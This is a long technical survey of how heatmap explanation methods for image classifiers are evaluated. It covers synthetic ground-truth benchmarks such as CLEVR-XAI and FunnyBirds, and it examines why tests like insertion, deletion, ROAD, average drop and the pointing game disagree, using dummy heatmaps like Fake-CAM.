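Comparing two networks exposes methods that highlight whatever is conspicuous, but it doesn't account for a network that uses only part of an object. If the object network recognised dogs by a tenth of their pixels, a perfectly faithful heatmap could average at most 0.1 over the dog, while a blob covering the whole animal could average 0.8. This may have helped Grad-CAM. Zhou and colleagues add that pictures with a grey background are off-distribution, so the scene network's failure on them doesn't prove that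 it ignored the objects. They also point out that the background pixels along the edge of a cut-out trace the object's outline, so a network could read the outline without using any of the object's pixels.

### Asking about one object among several

A question about a picture can determine which object in it matters. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered 10,000 scenes with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface and paired them with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene also supplies the sphere's outline. The dataset has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex.

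Their network reads the question, compares pairs of positions in the image and chooses one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues object to the IoU because it favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may use only part of it. They propose two other measures. Relevance mass is the score of the energy-based pointing game, with the mask $G$ in place of the box. Relevance rank takes the $K$ highest pixels, where $K$ is the size of the mask, and counts how many lie inside it:

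$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{rank} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap G|}{K}$$

Here $R_p$ is the heat on pixel $p$, and $P_{\text{top }K}$ is the set of the $K$ highest pixels.

Only relevance mass fully solves the problem of partial use. The heatmap with 40 marked pixels in a 400-pixel mask has a relevance mass of 1. But its top 400 pixels include 360 with no heat, and if those all lie outside the mask, its rank score is 0.1, the same as its IoU.

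These are some of the averages for correctly answered simple questions. The last column counts heat on any object as correct.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
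| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Guided backpropagation does surprisingly well for a method whose maps barely change when a network loses its trained weights. About four fifths of the heat that fell on objects fell on the right one (0.58 out of 0.72). If the method only traced edges, its heat would be spread over all the objects in the scene, so in this network the map clearly depends on the question.

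For Integrated Gradients, 26% of the heat lay on objects the question didn't ask about. The heatmap could be wrong, or the network may compare the sphere with its neighbours before answering. Arras and colleagues tried to resolve this by scoring only questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible nowhere else. The scores barely changed, and they conclude that the network focuses on the target. But that evidence comes from the same heatmaps that the masks are used to evaluate. Removing other objects from the scene and checking whether the answer changes would be an independent test. Arras and colleagues also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape.

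The settings of each method made a large difference to the scores. Arras and colleagues chose the settings that scored best against the masks, which can't be done for an ordinary photograph. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a reference image in the average colour of the training pictures, but 0.27 with the usual black reference, which would put it behind plain gradients.

### Making one region indispensable

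Instead of hoping that a network uses the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues make it impossible to do well without it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each one a new label by tossing a coin. Nothing in the photographs now predicts the label.
2. Alter every photograph whose new label is "positive", for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network on the result. If its accuracy on new photographs is well above 50%, it must be using the alteration.
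4. Measure the share of the heatmap's total, ignoring signs, that lies in the region where the alteration can appear.

The region has to include every place where an alteration could have been. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and label a photograph negative when there is no watermark there. Heat on the empty top edge of a negative photograph would then be correct, but a mask of the visible watermark would exclude it.

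The score should be close to 1, and a heatmap can reach that without filling the region. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. For the 70 networks with an accuracy above 95%, none of the five explanation methods consistently scored close to 1. The best, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A flat heatmap would score 40%.

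The methods found a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so a heatmap for a "negative" answer may mislead people about the reason for that answer. Only SHAP marked the watermark more strongly as it became more visible. This is little help in practice, because people most need these methods to find artefacts they haven't noticed.

Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the original labels, so that the birds themselves became partly informative. If a share $r$ of the labels stays the same, the original features alone give an accuracy of at most $r$. Shapley values then divide the credit for the network's accuracy. With $r = 0.7$ and a perfect network, the alteration raises the accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it comes first and from at most 0.7 to 1 if it comes second. Its average contribution is at least

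$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.7)\big] = 0.4$$

out of a total gain of 0.5, or 80%. In general the share is at least $1.5 - r$. SHAP followed this rule for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though it is an approximation of Shapley values.

This design gives a much firmer guarantee than an8Flower does, but Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate it when they say that features outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. With coin-toss labels, those features carry no information *by themselves*. But comparing the centre of a photograph with its surroundings helps to tell whether the centre has been darkened or the bird is just dark, and the surroundings then act as suppressors. Some heat outside the region could therefore be correct when the planted feature is a darkened centre or shifted colours. A watermark is a cleaner test because it is recognisable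 without its surroundings.

### Removing a beak without leaving a hole

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) base the ground truth on the network's behaviour. They render cartoon birds with five exchangeable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The part designs can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 of these combinations serve as classes. Because the birds are 3D models, the same bird can be rendered again without its beak, which leaves no grey patch in the picture.

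A bird without a beak would still be off-distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore randomly removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several classes, and all of them count as correct during training. Unlike in ROAR, they test the same network that they explain.

The most direct measure removes one part at a time and compares the drops in the class score with the heat on each part. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the score by 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the heatmap ranks the parts beak, tail, wings, eyes, feet. The rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, and the result is

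$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2} = 0.95$$

An uninformative heatmap would score about 0.5. The heat on a part is the sum over its pixels, so the 40 pixels are no longer a problem. A few strongly marked pixels on the beak count as much as faint heat all over it.

Other measures test sets of parts. Suppose a bird can be identified from either its beak and tail or its wings and feet. The network uses the wings and feet, but the heatmap marks the beak and tail. One measure only compares the marked parts with the sets that would be enough, so it gives this heatmap a perfect score. A second measure removes everything except the marked parts and checks whether the network gives the same answer. It probably won't, since the network has lost both parts it used. The first measure is a form of coverage and the second is an occlusion test, so the difference between them shows what coverage can miss. Input × gradient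 on a vision transformer scored 0.74 on the first measure and 0.59 on the second.

Hesse and colleagues combined their measures into one average for each of 24 pairs of network and method. These are some of the results:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input × gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

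BagNet had the highest average, 0.90. This network scores small patches separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap can describe it well. Some averages are misleading. LIME averaged 0.30 on VGG16 because the benchmark doesn't define two of the three components for LIME's kind of output and counts them as zero. On the remaining component, LIME tied with Grad-CAM at 0.91.

All the methods were weak at ranking the parts, with results for removing one part at a time ranging from 0.51 to 0.79 on the three networks in the table. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can't reliably show relative importance, or that one number per part is too simple a description of the network. Their measure assumes that the network processes each part separately, which they admit may not be true. Parts that can replace each other cause the same problem as the two wheels of the car.

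*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also defines importance by interventions. This approach fits the definition of faithfulness best, but it requires images whose parts can be removed cleanly and a network trained on images with parts removed.

### Sixteen benchmarks without an agreed winner

In February 2026, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, published what they describe as the first review of synthetic ground truths for explanations. It covers sixteen proposals for images, including an8Flower, the simulated cells of Tjoa and Guan, the four benchmarks above and composite grids such as DiFull. Between them, the sixteen tested 32 explanation methods. (Each of the reviewers had worked on one of the proposals.)

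The review sorts the sixteen proposals by seven properties: the type of picture elements, their position, the background, how the ground truth is defined, what values it takes, whether others can apply the test to their own images, and how the test scores a heatmap. Twelve equate the ground truth with the place where the class element appears, an assumption that the 40-pixel example calls into question. Three assign the importance in advance, and only FunnyBirds measures it by intervention. Twelve use binary masks, and thirteen score some form of spatial overlap. Five, all of them composites, work with a user's own images.

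Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find a clear lack of consensus on which explanation method is best. They see a kind of negative agreement in that some methods never come first, and suggest that those methods may be unreliable. That inference is weak because sixteen proposals with one winner each can have at most sixteen winners, so at least half of the 32 methods had to go without a win. Thirteen of the methods appeared in only one proposal and so had only one chance to win.

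The four benchmarks disagree over the winner partly because they tested different methods. TCAV came first in Yang and Kim's main comparison, LRP on CLEVR-XAI, SHAP on the altered photographs and BagNet on FunnyBirds. Apart from a variant of LRP for transformers on FunnyBirds, none of these four was tested in any of the other three benchmarks, so none could have come first in more than one.

Comparing only methods that several benchmarks share is fairer, but some disagreement remains. Grad-CAM had a higher contrast score than Integrated Gradients in Yang and Kim's test. On CLEVR-XAI, it had a much lower relevance mass (0.09 against 0.71). On FunnyBirds, it matched Integrated Gradients on one network and scored lower on the other two.

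Differences between the networks clearly explain some of this. The FunnyBirds table uses the same images, masks and measures throughout, yet Grad-CAM ranks first on VGG16 and second to last on the transformer. Retraining the same network changed the average by up to 0.04, so small differences mean little, but Grad-CAM's average fell by about 0.2.

The choice of mask seems to matter less, at least among masks of whole objects. For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues used four masks, ranging from only the objects the question singles out to every object in the scene. LRP's relevance mass rose from 0.82 to 0.96 as the mask grew, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The ranking might change more between a mask of a whole object and a mask of only the pixels the network used, but none of these studies compared the two.

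Measures rank methods differently when they test different things. Mass and rank gave similar orders on CLEVR-XAI because both score a heatmap higher when its heat falls on the target. Plain gradients did well in Yang and Kim's comparison of two inputs but badly in their comparison of two networks, and a method can easily have one of these strengths without the other.

The network and the size of the objects are both plausible causes of Grad-CAM's collapse on CLEVR-XAI. The averaging that caused Grad-CAM's errors on DiFull also loses information in a network that compares positions. The objects were also small, and Grad-CAM's relevance rank rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels, though larger targets are also easier to hit by chance. Yang and Kim's pasted objects were a third to a half the size of the scene. Because the benchmarks differ in all these respects, we can't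 tell from their published results how much each difference contributes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call for a unified framework, which would help most if it changed one factor at a time.

### Do results on simple images carry over to photographs?

A cartoon bird in FunnyBirds has five parts and clean edges, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may combine texture, shape and setting in ways that no designer planned. A method could therefore do well on FunnyBirds and still explain photographs wrongly.

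Yang and Kim accept that a good result on the benchmark guarantees nothing about real images, but they argue that the benchmark is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail a harder one too. Hesse and colleagues make a similar argument and also recommend using tests on natural images alongside their own. They had tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but their results changed little because the networks learned to ignore them.

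The reply is sound when the simple test is easier for the method being tested. If a method highlights the dog equally for a network that needs it and one that doesn't, we have no reason to expect it to do better in a crowded street. But an image that looks simple to a person can be difficult for a particular method. The small objects of CLEVR-XAI were hard for Grad-CAM's coarse grid, and the grey surface made a black reference image a poor choice for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM's failure there is a good reason to distrust it for small objects and for networks that compare positions, but it is much weaker evidence about how Grad-CAM performs with a large dog and an ordinary classifier.

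The problems persist in altered photographs, which are closer to real data. In *Feature salience* (2026), researchers added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in a training set, so that it helped to predict the label. In a second version, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. In a third, only the test photographs had it. The paper concludes that the heatmaps depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is. It also notes that a network may use an uninformative area as a suppressor, to separate the watermark from the picture beneath it, so some of the heat there may be faithful.

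Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers who plan to rely on heatmaps train a separate network that is certain to use a known feature, and check that their chosen method finds it before using it to explain the real network. For chest X-rays, developers could shuffle the labels, add a faint timestamp to one class and train the same type of network on the result. A method that misses this timestamp should not be used to argue that the real network ignores timestamps. If it finds the timestamp, it has passed a test on the right kind of image and network, but only for a feature that someone thought to plant.

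## Do the tests agree when they score the same heatmaps?

In the lake example, heatmap A scored better on deletion, but heatmap B scored better in the pointing game. Several research groups have run different tests on the same large sets of heatmaps to find out how common such splits are, and they found a great deal of disagreement. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (August 2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, still described evaluation as a persistent source of disagreement.

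### Eight methods on ImageNet

Vandersmissen and Oramas used eight explanation methods to compute heatmaps for ImageNet validation photographs on two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50. They scored the heatmaps with the pointing game, insertion, deletion, ROAD (a version of deletion that fills in the removed pixels less conspicuously) and average drop.

Average drop measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only what the heatmap marks. The evaluator scales the heatmap $H$ to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image $x$ by it, pixel by pixel, so that unmarked areas go dark. If $f$ is the network's output for the class, the drop for one image is

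$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; f(x) - f(H \odot x)\big)}{f(x)}$$

and the score is the average over all images. Lower is better. If the boat probability falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the drop is 30%. If it rises to 0.95, the drop counts as zero.

These are the scores for one of the networks:

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
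| AdaSISE | 92.8% | 47.1% | 0.166 |
| RISE | 91.9% | 14.0% | 0.170 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 97.0% | 0.447 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.3% | 15.0% | 0.201 |
| Occlusion | 83.7% | 94.8% | 0.238 |
| TAME | 83.3% | 27.5% | 0.206 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.7% | 96.9% | 0.292 |
| LRP | 80.3% | 66.3% | 0.199 |

(AdaSISE works like RISE but makes its masks from the network's own feature maps. TAME trains a small extra network to produce the heatmaps.)

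SmoothGrad comes third in the pointing game and last in the other two columns. The paper plots insertion and deletion as curves. The four methods with coarse heatmaps (AdaSISE, RISE, Grad-CAM and TAME) did better on insertion, and the other four did better on deletion.

Vandersmissen and Oramas then measured agreement on ResNet-50. For each explanation method separately, they correlated the scores that its heatmaps got from one test with the scores they got from another:

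| Pair of tests | Correlation, lowest to highest of the eight methods |
|---|---|
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 |
| Average drop and insertion, deletion or ROAD | −0.35 to 0.41 |
| Pointing game and any other test | −0.30 to 0.09 |

They conclude that insertion and deletion embody opposite ideas of a good heatmap, and that the pointing game is almost unrelated to the rest.

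### Easy photographs can look like disagreement

The first conclusion depends on the direction of the scores. A good heatmap should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so a negative correlation between the raw scores would mean that the two tests agree. Vandersmissen and Oramas write that they first made all scores run in the same direction, in which case a negative correlation means that the tests disagree. But they interpret the result as high insertion scores going with low deletion scores, which is agreement.

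The rest of their results don't show which they did, and they may not have aligned the scores in every comparison. For Grad-CAM, the pointing game correlates at 0.08 with deletion and at −0.08 with ROAD, although deletion and ROAD run in the same direction and correlate at 0.92 with each other.

Even if they did align insertion and deletion, the correlation need not say anything about heatmaps. Suppose two methods, A and B, get these scores on two photographs:

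| Photograph | Insertion, A | Insertion, B | Deletion, A | Deletion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Method A beats method B on both tests for both photographs, so the tests agree completely about which method is better. But the network stays confident about the easy photograph even when much of it is missing, which raises the area under both curves. A larger area improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. Each method therefore scores better on insertion for the easy photograph and better on deletion for the hard one, giving an aligned correlation of −1 within each method.

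A correlation across photographs mainly shows whether two tests give poor scores on the same photographs. Someone choosing an explanation method needs to know whether the tests rank the methods alike. Average drop and ROAD, for example, correlate at between −0.05 and 0.41 across photographs, but the rankings of the eight methods based on their columns in the first table correlate at 0.74.

Deletion and ROAD scores correlate strongly across photographs, but the two gradient methods, which did well on deletion, have the worst ROAD scores in the table. Vandersmissen and Oramas cite the correlation when they suggest weighing ROAD's sounder theory against the speed of simpler deletion tests, but it doesn't show that the faster test would rank the same method best.

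### What blurring does to the scores

To see how much the shape of a heatmap matters, Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the speckled maps of the two gradient methods and scored them again:

| Test | Integrated Gradients, before and after | SmoothGrad, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 96.9% → 45.0% | 97.0% → 49.1% |
| ROAD | 0.292 → 0.213 | 0.447 → 0.185 |
| Pointing game | 81.7% → 82.1% | 89.5% → 89.0% |

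The insertion score also improved, and the deletion score got slightly worse. The blur moved SmoothGrad from last place to third on ROAD, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that blurring nearly always helps on that test.

Average drop changes so much because of the multiplication. If a heatmap has a few pixels near 1 and most of the rest at 0.02, the network gets a photograph at 2% of its normal brightness with some bright specks. It can't recognise anything in that, however well chosen the specks are. A blurred heatmap leaves more of the picture visible. To correct for this, Vandersmissen and Oramas propose keeping full brightness for the half of the pixels with the highest heatmap values and removing the rest, so that every heatmap reveals the same area. With this change, the correlation between average drop and insertion had the same sign for all eight methods, whereas before the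 sign had varied.

The blur experiment also supports part of their claim about insertion and deletion. The same change to a heatmap improved one score and worsened the other, and differences in photograph difficulty can't explain this because the photographs were the same. But the experiment shows only that the two tests give better scores to differently shaped heatmaps.

### The advice against the pointing game

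Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against using the pointing game to evaluate explanations. They argue that it assumes good localisation is a sign of a good explanation, and that this assumption fails, for example, when a network has to tell similar classes apart by small details. They add that its results hardly correlate with those of the other tests and barely change with blurring.

The argument about localisation is sound, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each heatmap either hits or misses, and 80% to 93% of them hit. At a hit rate of 92%, the correlation with a score that has a bell-shaped distribution can't exceed about 0.55. Many hits on ImageNet are probably also luck, because one large object often fills much of the picture. These effects pull the correlation towards zero, but they can't explain why it is often slightly negative.

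The small effect of blurring counts in the pointing game's favour, because a good test should not reward a blur. The advice is still right for anyone who wants to measure faithfulness, but it has little bearing on whether the game measures how well a heatmap picks out one class in a crowded scene, which is what Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed it for.

Oramas helped devise feature coverage and co-wrote the protocol that extended it to photographs. In this study, Vandersmissen and Oramas call tests with a known ground truth the most accurate kind, but note that masks are expensive, often depend on human judgement and usually come with simpler images. They could not include feature coverage in the comparison because ImageNet has no masks of the relevant features.

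### Does the winner change from one photograph to the next?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a set of checks from psychological testing. One of them treats each photograph as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods. If the test is reliable, the examiners should produce similar rankings. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they do:

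$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every photograph, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. A good test needs a high alpha, but a high alpha doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test that ranked the methods alphabetically would also have an alpha of 1.

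Tomsett and colleagues trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and scored four explanation methods and an edge detector. They used AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and a test that correlates each pixel's heatmap value with the effect of removing that pixel alone. The scores varied widely between images and depended on details such as what replaced the removed pixels. The tests did not seem to measure the same thing. They conclude that published rankings of explanation methods can be untrustworthy, especially as a guide to a single heatmap.

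Another of their checks is whether an image that scores high with one explanation method also scores high with the others. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* also uses this check, and notes that scores can help identify difficult images. But a test can pass just because the photograph affects the score much more than the heatmap does, as in the example of the easy and hard photographs.

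In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 14 tests and eight image collections ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Alpha was low for most tests, though higher on the simplest images. Which method scored better also depended on the collection. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's heatmaps over several reference images, scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most tests, but worse on most of the handwritten digits.

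Most pairs of tests correlated only weakly. Among the exceptions were removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first, which had a strong negative correlation. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the two are largely redundant and that running one is enough. Vandersmissen and Oramas found a similar correlation between removing and inserting the most relevant pixels first, but drew the opposite conclusion. The two pairs are closely related, because inserting the most relevant pixels first is the same as removing the least relevant first if both use the same fill and run over the whole image. Both studies correlated scores across images, so neither conclusion is secure.

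One of the 14 tests, impact coverage, is close to feature coverage. The evaluator pastes onto the photograph a patch designed to make the network change its answer. The score is the IoU between the patch and the heatmap's highest pixels, counting as many pixels as the patch contains. The rankings from impact coverage were among the most consistent from photograph to photograph. It tended to favour coarse heatmaps, while deletion favoured other methods. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that only a few pixels of the patch may matter to the network, in which case a precise heatmap would mark just those and get a low score.

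### LATEC: 378,000 scores

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 tests on images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. It includes 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. The images include retinal scans as well as ImageNet photographs. Eleven of the tests concern faithfulness, and the rest measure how stable or how simple the heatmaps are. LATEC leaves out tests that use synthetic ground truths and localisation tests, which need annotated boxes. But its faithfulness tests show how much tests can disagree even when they are all meant to measure the same property.

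Klein and colleagues checked whether the eleven faithfulness tests gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. On images this was so in 44% of cases on average. It was always so for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images, and never for occlusion. These are some of the ranks on images, from 1 (best) to 17:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Region perturbation |
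|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Score-CAM | 9 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 8 | 3 |

Methods tend to rank higher on tests that work in a similar way. Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation, which removes whole patches, but fifteenth on deletion, which removes small groups of pixels. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity between occlusion and region perturbation, which both replace patches of the image.

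The table is also relevant to the dispute about insertion and deletion. Across methods, LATEC found that these two tests correlated positively with each other and that ROAD correlated negatively with both. In the other study, deletion and ROAD correlated strongly across photographs. Other differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy, but we would expect it if the correlations across photographs mostly reflected how hard the photographs were.

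LATEC also contradicts the earlier finding that coarse heatmaps do well on insertion. Part of the reason may be that Vandersmissen and Oramas inserted the pixels into a uniform image, while Klein and colleagues inserted them into a blurred one.

LATEC recommends using many tests and reporting both a method's average rank and how much its ranks vary. The variation is useful, but the average is harder to defend because it depends on which tests are in the set. Three of the eleven tests (insertion, deletion and a close relative of deletion) change the image in small steps and give similar rankings, so together they count three times as much as ROAD. If the set included more tests that remove patches, occlusion's average rank of 9.3 would probably improve.

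### Heatmaps that explain nothing

If two tests disagree, a heatmap known to be worthless can help show which is at fault. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built one called Fake-CAM in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Every pixel in it is 1 except the top left one, which is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this heatmap changes almost nothing, so the average drop is close to zero.

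Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) tried Fake-CAM on other tests in *Opti-CAM*. The table combines the two papers' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all in percentages. The last three rows come from *Opti-CAM*.

| Test | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Does Fake-CAM win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 0.4 | 33.0 | yes |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 38.1 | 17.5 | no |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 38.7 | 48.5 | no |
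| ADCC (higher is better) | 0.01 | 75.3 | no |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 99.8 | 69.8 | yes |
| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | 28.5 | 33.3 | no |
| Average gain (higher is better) | 1.6 | 17.6 | no |

Fake-CAM almost certainly wins the pointing game because the lenient rule for ties favours flat heatmaps. The energy-based version puts Fake-CAM below Grad-CAM, but only by about five points. Zhang, Torres and colleagues propose average gain as a companion to average drop. It rewards heatmaps that make the network more confident, which a heatmap that leaves the photograph unchanged can't do.

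ADCC is the remedy of Poppi and colleagues. It combines average drop with two other quantities. Coherency is high if the heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. Complexity is the total amount of heat. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

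For Score-CAM on VGG-16, coherency is 0.94, complexity 0.20 and average drop 0.26, which gives a combined score of 0.82. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost exactly 1, so the middle fraction becomes very large and the combined score is close to zero. The score is therefore low for a heatmap that marks everything, but it may not be low for a subtler fake. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* reports that one can construct naive heatmaps that do well on both complexity and average drop.

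The Opti-CAM paper also used the object's bounding box as a heatmap. On VGG16, showing the network only the box gave an average drop of 67.2%, while showing it everything except the box gave 44.0%, so a heatmap with perfect localisation did worse than its opposite. The paper presents this as evidence that networks use context, but the size of the visible area could equally explain it. A flat heatmap's energy-based score is the average share of the picture inside the boxes, so the 28.5% scored by Fake-CAM's nearly flat heatmap suggests that the background was much larger than the boxes.

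Opti-CAM computes its heatmap by maximising the class score of the masked image, and it had an average drop of 1.5% on ResNet-50. But it did worse than Grad-CAM on insertion, deletion and both pointing games. So the best score on average drop is weak evidence that a heatmap is good, even when the heatmap depends on the network.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared nine real methods with three other dummies: random values, an edge detector and a smooth blob always in the middle of the image. They ran 14 tests, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No faithfulness test consistently put the three dummies at the bottom. Deletion ranked the random heatmap well on ResNet-50, probably because black pixels scattered across an image disrupt the network whatever they cover. Another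 test, which checks whether the output rises steadily as more important pixels are added, ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

Tests of other properties also had weaknesses. Two tests measure how much a heatmap changes after randomising the network's weights or picking another class. They correctly gave low scores to the edge detector and the blob, which never change, but in most cases they gave high scores to the random heatmap, because it changes every time. The blob correctly scored best on two tests of stability, which shows that stability alone is no sign of a good explanation.

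Stassin and colleagues also varied the fill and compared the resulting rankings of the twelve methods. For deletion, the correlation between two fills was sometimes below 0.2. Only the version that removes whole patches stayed above 0.85 throughout. Vandersmissen and Oramas, who measured agreement across photographs rather than across methods, had found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between versions of deletion and concluded that such choices hardly affect the ranking.

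Scores based on masks should also be compared with those of dummy heatmaps. A completely filled heatmap would have been a useful baseline in the 2026 chest X-ray benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, where one high-scoring method marked nearly the whole image.

### Faulty tests or different questions?

Average drop ranks Fake-CAM above every real method, while deletion ranks it below them. Average drop is wrong, because Fake-CAM contains no information about the network. The pointing game is also wrong about Fake-CAM when it uses its lenient rule for ties. Revealing the same area for every heatmap fixes average drop, and drawing one of the tied pixels at random fixes the pointing game.

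No remedy of this kind would make deletion and the pointing game agree about the lake photograph, because the network depends most on the water but only a peak on the boat counts as a hit. Both results are correct. Insertion and deletion can also correctly give different results when a network has two clues and needs only one. In the 2022 preprint of their study, Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the distinction between necessity and sufficiency might explain the low correlations between tests.

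The hardest difference to explain is between deletion and ROAD on coarse heatmaps, because both tests are meant to measure faithfulness and each has a known fault. Deletion can rank a random heatmap highly, and ROAD gives a heatmap a better score after it is blurred. Either fault could explain why Grad-CAM ranks twelfth on deletion and fourth on ROAD. Averaging in more tests wouldn't show which fault is responsible. That would require comparing the two tests on a network known to use particular evidence, with heatmaps of the same coarseness.
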